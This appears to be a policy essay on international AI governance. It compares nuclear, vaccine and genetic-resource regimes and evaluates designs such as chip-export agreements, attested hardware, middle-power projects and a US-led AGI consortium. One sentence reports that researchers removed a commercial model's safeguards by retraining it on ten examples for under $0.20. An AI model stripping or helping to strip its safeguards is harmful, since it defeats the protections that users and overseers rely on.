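In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union competed to supply friendly countries with research reactors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it for weapons. Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they could expect help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

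India stayed outside the treaty and in 1974 tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, responded by agreeing on common export conditions. Their forum became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members and decides by consensus. Since 1992 its members have generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear activities under inspection. They made an exception for India in 2008. As in Wassenaar, each government still issues its own licences.

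One buyer, the United Arab Emirates, promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two steps that can produce material for a bomb. It could then obtain American nuclear technology, and a South Korean company built it four reactors.

The arrangement has had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and all have nuclear weapons, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Treaty members couldn't agree on a final text at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. But the rules changed who gets nuclear technology and on what terms, so this was coordination in the strict sense.

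Roberts and colleagues present nuclear governance as the most centralised model for AI, with the IAEA setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling access to materials. In practice, the IAEA inspects, while supplier governments decide most sales through their own group and their licences. Several bodies shared the work, and two hostile superpowers backed all of them. Both superpowers would have been less safe if more countries had nuclear weapons, so they gained about equally from the deal. Rivals can reach this kind of agreement in the small model.

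### What else differed between the cases

The number of bodies doesn't predict which talks succeeded. Three other factors fit the results better. Below, "suppliers" are those who have the finished product or technology, such as vaccines or reactors, and "recipients" are those who want it.

The first is how well suppliers can do without a deal. A seed company can often breed from material it already has, and international gene banks hold hundreds of thousands of other samples. Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell reactors, but the buyer might then build its own facilities without inspection, which was a danger to the suppliers themselves.

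The value of what recipients can withhold also matters. Suppose a company can sell 100 million doses of a pandemic vaccine at $10 each, and each costs $4 to make. Its profit is $600 million. Under the WHO terms it would sell 80 million doses normally, provide 10 million at cost and give away 10 million:

80 million × $6 + 10 million × $0 − 10 million × $4 = $440 million

The terms cost the company $160 million. If it had no other source for a virus sample, it would accept them in return for one, because $440 million is better than nothing. But it would refuse if another country would supply the same sample after a short delay that cost only $30 million in lost sales.

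In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) argues against the proposed contracts because pathogens usually have several sources, so withholding them gives unreliable leverage and slows research. He wants governments to impose the duty to share when they authorise a product for sale. This would give more leverage to rich countries with large markets, but several of their governments oppose binding contracts. A small country that refused to authorise a vaccine during a pandemic would mainly hurt its own people.

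Providers have more bargaining power when users have no other source, as with rooibos tea. The plant grows commercially only in South Africa, where national law protects the Khoi and San peoples' knowledge. In 2019 the Khoi and San got the whole industry to sign an agreement that pays them about 1.5% of the farm-gate price, according to Down To Earth. Indonesia had a similar advantage in 2007, when it had many of the known human cases of H5N1.

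The last difference is whether anyone can check compliance. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and install cameras, although Iraq still hid a weapons programme from them before 1991. Rooibos buyers purchase a physical crop, so what they owe is easy to calculate. A company that uses a genetic sequence from an open database may leave no trace of it in the final product, and Love thinks tracking such use may be impractical. If so, we would expect vague commitments and voluntary payments under Fearon's account of bargaining, which is roughly what the Cali Fund has.

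### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Resource | Can suppliers do without a deal? | What recipients could withhold | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, they have other buyers | Money, electricity, land, minerals, political support | Location fairly well, use with difficulty |
| Closed model weights | Yes, they can sell the model as a service | Access to their market | Hardly, once a copy has left |
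| Training data | Often, because much is already public | Rare data, such as medical records or small languages | Hardly, once a copy has left |

Of chips, data and models, chips are the most like nuclear technology. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so chips do have a physical bottleneck, although Roberts and colleagues argue that AI doesn't face the same ones as nuclear materials. Their argument does hold for data and open models. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, much as they count fuel rods. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a forbidden training run can look like ordinary commercial work from outside. Chatham House judges that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

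The United States has weaker incentives than in the nuclear case, because a country without AI chips doesn't threaten it the way an uninspected weapons programme would. American companies also have plenty of customers at home, so a buyer that needs a licence has to offer something else that Washington wants, as the Emirates did. Ethiopia's health ministry has very little to offer, but it needs only money and a seller to buy eight chips.

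Rivalry can increase access as well as reduce it. The United States supplies some countries partly to keep them from turning to China, and China offers training and open models partly to win partners. The Cold War superpowers supplied research reactors to other countries for similar reasons. Countries that both sides want to attract can gain access, but countries lose out if one side suspects them of helping the other. Indonesia and Malaysia seem to be in both positions, because the United States wants their business but also requires a licence for chips sold to them.

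Data is more like viruses and genetic sequences, because poorer countries may be the ones with something to share. A developer that wants a good medical model in Amharic needs text and recordings that only Ethiopians can provide, so the ministry might ask for free use of the finished model in return. It would lose that leverage if it published the data first, or if the developer could get enough Amharic text elsewhere.

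Fragmentation also explains the deadlock over data more convincingly than the one over chips. The imaginary hospitals in Munich, Osaka and Shanghai all wanted to cooperate, and much of their difficulty came from incompatible laws, so an agreed set of rules would have helped them. By contrast, a single decision-maker already controls most exports of advanced chips, so a lack of authority isn't why some buyers can't get a licence.

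Fragmentation and rivalry are both poor explanations for the delay over the UN's proposed AI fund, because a single body is handling it and no state has publicly opposed it. Like the Plant Treaty's fund, the AI fund is weak because contributions are voluntary, so each donor does better if somebody else pays.

### Commercial AI and strategic AI

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argues that the term "regime complex" fits only part of the subject. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can match or exceed people across many kinds of task. Max separates commercial systems, which companies sell to the public, from systems that states build for defence and intelligence. Many bodies with overlapping rules deal with commercial systems, and the people involved often meet to solve practical problems. Opposing camps build the military systems, keep secrets from each other, and have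 no shared rules or inspections. Max concludes that better institutions can't fix a problem of this sort.

On this view, fragmentation and rivalry each explain a different part of the deadlock. Talks on language tools for hospitals could succeed while talks on the most powerful models fail. But the same chips and models can serve both purposes, and Max accepts that governments fight over the boundary between the two and can move it. The US order on Fable 5 moved a product on general sale across that boundary for 18 days, although the UN, the G7 and the other forums had not changed.

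Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive alongside military competition, citing Russia's energy sales to Europe, which continued for years after relations broke down in 2014. That example is weaker now, because after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to less than 20% in 2024. Commercial cooperation can last through a long political crisis and then shrink quickly, so buyers of foreign AI services have good reason to keep a fallback.

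Roberts and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from climate policy, where governments made more progress once they encouraged states, cities and companies to act separately. This is one reason they would rather strengthen the existing AI bodies than found a central one. They concede that AI involves more competition between states than climate does. Separate action is also harder with chips, because a city can't supply itself with advanced chips the way it can cut its own emissions.

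### Why three cases can't settle the question

Three disputes are too few to separate the effects of the number of bodies, rivalry, leverage, alternatives and inspections. The nuclear case differs from the other two in almost all of these respects. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA also benefited from broad agreement on the existential danger of nuclear weapons, and that no such agreement exists for AI.

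Rivalry may itself increase the number of bodies, because states that already disagree have more reason to found competing institutions, as China did with WAICO. Deadlock would then be common where there are many bodies, even if the bodies did nothing to cause it. States may also take an issue to a single organisation because they expect to agree there, which would make single bodies look more effective than they are.

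Failed talks are also harder to study than successful ones, because they may leave only a short communiqué rather than a treaty text and a list of members. Much of the detail about Lima and the WHO talks comes from campaign groups that support one side, and delegates have reason to blame others. Some results may also change. If WHO members finish their annex in May 2027, the single body will look slow but successful.

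### A comparison that could separate the causes

A laboratory experiment could vary fragmentation and rivalry separately. Researchers would ask pairs of players to divide 100 tokens before a deadline. Half the pairs would know which of two forums would set the terms if they failed to agree. In the other pairs, each player would receive a different hint about which forum would decide, so both could expect to do well by waiting. The researchers would also add rivalry to half the pairs in each group by deducting half a token from each player for every token the other received, which corresponds to k = 0.5 in the model.

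Suppose these shares of pairs reached a deal (the numbers are invented):

| | One known forum | Two possible forums |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 80% | 55% |
| Rivalry | 40% | 35% |

Uncertainty about the forum would then lower the success rate by 25 percentage points among ordinary players but by only 5 among rivals. Merging institutions would be worthwhile mainly for states that already get on. If the drop were just as large among rivals, the case for a single AI body would be much stronger.

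Students dividing tokens may not behave as governments do, so researchers would also need to study real negotiations. They could list every proposal to share a resource, including those that never reached formal talks, and record the conditions at the start: how many bodies had a claim, whether the resource had military uses, what alternatives each side had and how easily anyone could check compliance. They could then compare proposals that were similar in everything except the number of bodies. The WHO's flu framework and unfinished annex allow the opposite comparison, because the leverage changed while the body stayed the same.

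WAICO offers another way to test whether extra forums encourage states to hold out. If they do, its members should become more demanding at the UN, relative to similar developing countries that didn't sign, once they can turn to WAICO for help. Signatories chose to join, so the two groups may have differed from the beginning. Ratification dates could reduce this problem, because parliaments often take months to approve a treaty for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could record each country's position before and after ratification, and the UN's second Dialogue in May 2027 would be one of the first occasions to compare them.

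## Which institutional designs are most likely to produce coordination?

Governments are already proposing new institutions without waiting for better evidence on what causes deadlock. Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members on 21 September 2026 to explore a new body for frontier AI (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Judging by the record so far, a design is most likely to produce coordination if at least one major supplier joins, inspectors can already check what it requires, and no single unwilling state can block it. Most of the large proposals fail to meet one or more of these conditions. Some smaller changes look more promising, such as requiring suppliers to give notice before they cut off access.

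### One central body or several linked ones?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other international bodies to weigh the case for a central AI body. They argue that it would have more power over its members and over rival organisations, and that taking part would cost less, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that can't send people to every meeting. But they also find that central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change, and that strict rules discourage states from joining. Forum shopping and policy coordination could be arguments for or against centralisation.

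Their examples support both sides. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Climate and ozone negotiators worked under separate treaties, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction. But large negotiations are slow too. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

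The hardest problem for a central body is getting the right states to join. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later left. Cihon and colleagues expect an AI body to face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership. A body without the United States would have few chips to distribute. Supporters could argue for starting with a few willing states and a narrow subject, then adding members and rules later. Cihon and colleagues think such a design might work but warn that a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better efforts. They also suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure wouldn't solve it.

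The 22 leaders who signed the declaration envision a body that would set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the declaration asks states to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution. It also calls for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of testing models, but it doesn't ask anyone to share chips or models.

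The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons to prefer several linked bodies. They can work on different tasks at once, each can admit the states that suit its task, and they can make progress without a treaty. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, add that duplication can be useful because one body may succeed where another fails. They compare such a network to the governance of the internet, which has no central governing body. A non-profit manages its domain names, and other groups of engineers, companies and users agree on technical standards.

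The main objection to linked bodies is that nobody has to decide anything. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that they can also leave gaps, duplicate work and make forum shopping easier. It proposes that states agree on shared principles from the start and include rivals in some of the talks. That could help with testing methods or incident reports, where everyone gains from using the same system. The internet is a good model for those subjects, because each network benefits from connecting to the others, but a poor one for chips, which countries compete for. Kerry and colleagues themselves accept that rules on military AI depend on the United States and China agreeing first.

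For access, then, the number of bodies matters less than whether a supplier belongs to the one that decides.

### How the main designs compare

| Design | Who may join | How it decides | What suppliers gain | How it checks compliance | If another body disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central UN body | All states | Not settled | Common safety standards | Not settled | It prevails only if states agree to rank it first |
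| Linked existing bodies | Differs by body | Each keeps its own rule | Freedom to choose a forum | Each checks its own members, if it can | No agreed answer |
| Chip exports tied to national rules | States with certified rules | Supplier governments, using an agency's findings | Less fear of unsafe AI abroad | Chip registry, audits, inspections | Suppliers can still refuse to sell |
| Middle-power partnership | States that contribute money, chips, data or staff | Appointed managers under state oversight | A large customer | Members run the project themselves | It can continue while it has chips |
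| Weights on attested chips | Users with approved hardware | Several governments together | A wider market with some control after sale | Chips sign records of their use | One government alone can't cut off a user |
| Joint project led by the US | Allies first, then other investors | Votes in proportion to investment | Shared costs and secure supplies | Shared control of data centres and weights | Its treaty binds only its members |

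### Chips in return for national safety rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, three of which work together to control who can import advanced chips:

- Each country regulates its own frontier developers. They notify the government before a very large training run, protect the weights, report on large data centres and share safety tests.
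- An International AI Agency sets common standards and checks whether countries meet them. It also promotes wider access to AI.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.

The fourth is a joint AI project between the United States and its allies.

The rules would apply to few users. Belfield starts from a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American, European and British policy had roughly converged on by 2024. The Ethiopian health ministry's eight chips would need about 400 years at full speed to perform that many operations. Belfield also estimates that the rules would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

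Supplier countries would keep their leverage because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that broke the rules couldn't rely on its stockpile for long. Suppliers would also have a reason to cooperate, because those that regulate their own developers don't want them to lose business to developers in a country with no rules.

Belfield says the agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The closest existing group is Pax Silica. The United States, Japan and South Korea were among the ten signatories of its November declaration, and the Netherlands was expected to follow a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Taiwan was not among the ten, and the declaration doesn't make chip sales depend on a buyer's AI rules.

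The United States, the largest supplier, could block the plan by itself, and it may not want to join. It revoked its own reporting rules for large training runs in January 2025, so unless it adopted new ones, it might fail the test it applied to its customers. It can also impose conditions alone, as it did in its deal with the United Arab Emirates.

Critics could object that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed advanced AI and states that are not. Belfield accepts that it could look unfair and that it would give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. He replies that export controls already have both problems, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to join. This is a good reply for countries that now depend on separate deals, because they would know how to qualify. It is weaker for China, which Belfield expects to stay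 outside at first.

The best precedent is the nuclear suppliers' system, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for technology. The United States wrote the AI Diffusion Rule alone and later abandoned it, which suggests that rules written by one country are less likely to produce coordination.

### What inspectors can check today

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware, from ones that are ready to use to ones that exist only as ideas. A chip agreement could begin with the first few in this selection:

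| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Site visits, electricity use | Ready |
| Who owns a chip | Registry of serial numbers | Needs engineering work |
| Where a chip is | Timed signals | Needs engineering work |
| How much computing it has done | Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research |
| Whether a training run followed the rules | Cryptographic record of training | Needs research |
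| Whether several governments approved a run | Shared digital keys | No prototype |

Timed signals can show the farthest a chip could be from a server because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Addis Ababa sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and the reply arrives after two milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

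Working out what a chip is doing is harder. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. Even that accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 computing jobs were AI training and the software classified both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time, it would flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980.

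A tamper-resistant meter would help, but chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they had started in April 2026, it would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for today's suppliers to insist on meters. Governments that want an agreement sooner should limit it to what they can verify through registries, location checks and site visits.

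### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the United States and China to develop frontier models jointly. A few main sites would hold most of the staff and computing power. Members would contribute money, equipment, data or people and receive rights to the models. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, so that governments wouldn't have to negotiate every decision.

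The June order against Anthropic strengthened the case for such a project. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). In October, Canada's AI minister called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match either leader alone but can keep some choice by acting together.

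The cost projections in the blueprint extend past trends, with training runs becoming 2.4 times as expensive each year and the computer clusters behind them 1.9 times:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries could split the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each, though the projections may be too low. Abecassis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times their figure. The cost of a run also excludes staff, and a leading developer does far more than one run. At early 2025 prices, $5.7 billion would buy at most about 178,000 H200 chips, even if none of it went to servers, while Anthropic was using the equivalent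 of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The blueprint also relied on five European gigafactories for computing power by 2027, but none is open yet. If all five opened and gave the project every chip, it would have 500,000. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's GB300, they would match the computing power of more than a million H100s, which is enough for serious work but less than OpenAI used in December 2025. The project couldn't count on all of them, because much of the capacity will go to paying customers.

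Staff may be easier to find. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who left their home countries years ago and might not return.

The United States could block the project by refusing to license chips, so members would depend on American hardware instead of American models. That would still be better in one respect, because chips they already owned would keep working after a cut-off. Verification is less of a problem than in a chip treaty because members would run the machines together. The closest success is the JUPITER supercomputer, but building at a larger scale is much harder, as the delayed gigafactories show.

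Whether the project is worth its cost depends on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays at about six months, most members could download an open model and spend the money on using it well. If it grows, they would have more reason to build their own model, but catching up would be harder. Winter-Levy recommends looking for leverage in the supply chain, which is useful in almost every scenario. The Netherlands has this leverage through ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable.

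Middle powers could also use their position as customers. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that these countries open their combined markets only to developers that accept safety tests and independent audits. This would cost much less than building a frontier model and would need no chips. But a developer might stay away, and the countries would then lose the access they wanted. A condition that developers can easily meet is therefore more likely to work than a demand for their model weights.

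### Running protected weights on approved chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) wants poorer countries to keep their access to model weights, with more of the safeguards built into the chips. He argues that restricting downloads pushes people towards services and hardware that nobody monitors. Safeguards inside a model offer limited protection, since researchers have removed them from a commercial model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

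His proposal relies on attestation, a way for a chip to prove what it is running. The chip has a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a statement about its software. An outside checker can then confirm that the statement came from that chip and that the software is on an approved list. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
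- Each copy of a frontier-level model runs only on registered hardware.
- Chips report regularly that they still comply, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The second rule can't apply to ordinary open weights, because people can download them and run them on older chips that lack such controls. A developer would have to encrypt the weights and let only approved chips unlock them. That would create a level of access between using a model through a service and holding a copy. The health ministry could run a frontier model on its own machines, and nurses' questions would stay in the country. But the ministry couldn't inspect or freely copy the weights, and it would still depend on whoever renewed its licence.

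Current hardware can't support this for large models. Ansari reports that the protection on Nvidia's H100 didn't yet cover several chips working together, and a trillion-weight model needs eight. Protected ordinary processors can handle small models, but in one study that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average twelve times as fast.

Nvidia, the model's developer or the US government could each block the scheme. Buyers might also refuse it, since few governments want foreigners to be able to slow their hospitals' computers. Gomes would therefore require several governments to approve any shutdown, with public logs and an expiry date for the rules. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking. A country that broke the rules would first be monitored more closely, then lose its certification. It would face export controls only for serious or repeated violations.

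The closest precedent is an American programme, begun in 2007, that lets approved foreign companies receive sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. The recent Emirati deal works in much the same way. Both show that a supplier will sometimes accept monitoring instead of requiring a licence for each shipment, but the United States chose the buyers itself.

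### A joint project led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Members would stop training frontier models outside it. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Belfield's fourth institution is a similar partnership of governments and companies.

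Cost is one reason to share. Belfield thought a leading training run in 2030 might need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI counted worldwide in its 2026 report.

Under the Forethought plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

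The founders together would hold 67%, just above two-thirds. But companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the countries' votes were counted as shares of the remaining 77%, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and could pass the first test alone. The treaty would have to fix the US voting share at 52% to prevent this. Otherwise, only the second test would restrain the United States, by requiring the support of five other founders.

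The plan offers something to countries outside the project. Ethiopia, for example, can't afford to train frontier models. It could promise not to train them in exchange for cheap but restricted access to the project's models and roughly 0.1% of the shares. This would be a better offer for its health ministry than any declaration has produced so far.

The United States could prevent the project by not joining, and it currently rejects anything that resembles global governance. American developers would also resist giving up their own frontier training. Forethought's proposal is tentative about the details and is mainly meant to have a plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

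The technical protections aren't ready either. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to an off-switch for the data centres, so that the United States couldn't simply take over. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and found no prototype for shared control of training runs. Members would also need to know that nobody was training a frontier model in secret.

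The proposal's model is Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held more than half the shares at first, and members replaced their interim rules with permanent ones in 1973. The Americans had a reason to share, because a worldwide satellite network needed ground stations in other countries. Today they need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make AI chips, but they can already buy the chips without giving anyone a vote. Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, for which allies shared the costs and the United States kept control. That project delivered its aircraft late and over budget.

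### Changes that need no new organisation

Willing states can apply an agreement provisionally, before all the legal steps are complete. Countries applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for almost half a century before the WTO replaced it, and a group of WTO members now plans something similar for e-commerce. Applying a chip agreement early would help only if a supplier took part. Fearon's model implies that an expiry date would make agreement easier. For example, a trial agreement covering one generation of chips could lapse after three years unless members renewed it.

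In a deference clause, one institution promises to follow another's finding on a particular question. Nuclear suppliers already rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections in this way. An AI version could bar a licensing office from requiring a third assessment if two safety institutes have approved a buyer's security. In the earlier example of two forums, a clause like this would settle in advance which forum decides one point, without ranking them on everything else. The United States would lose little, because it could keep the final decision on the licence. Buyers would not have to satisfy several sets of inspectors.

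Under a consensus rule, one member can hold up a whole budget, but donors won't pay into a fund if recipients can outvote them. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, addresses this with a fallback vote when its council can't agree. A decision then needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors that gave 60% of the money. If the proposed UN fund for AI used this rule and had eight donors and 32 recipients, the recipients couldn't spend the money against the main donors' wishes, and the donors couldn't impose a plan that most recipients opposed. The rule might make donors less wary, though it wouldn't oblige them to give.

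Advance notice of a cut-off would give users time to adjust. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June order, but the November chip rules gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so Washington can give notice when it chooses to. If the health ministry needed 30 days to move its nurses' tool to another model, a 30-day notice period would prevent any interruption.

Governments would insist on an exception for emergencies, and they could abuse it. One safeguard would be for emergency orders to expire after ten days unless officials renewed them with written reasons. The June order lasted 18 days, so officials would have had to justify it at least once. Another safeguard would be to let hospitals and other essential services keep an older model during the emergency.

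Advance notice of a cutoff is easy to verify, because customers can see when the warning came and when the service stopped. It doesn't require a supplier to give up chips or weights, and it would make foreign customers less anxious to find another supplier. Washington could still refuse to limit its own freedom to act, but a group of middle powers could make a notice clause a condition of their government contracts with developers, with an exception for legal orders. That would protect customers from a company's own decisions while their governments tried to get the same promise from the United States.
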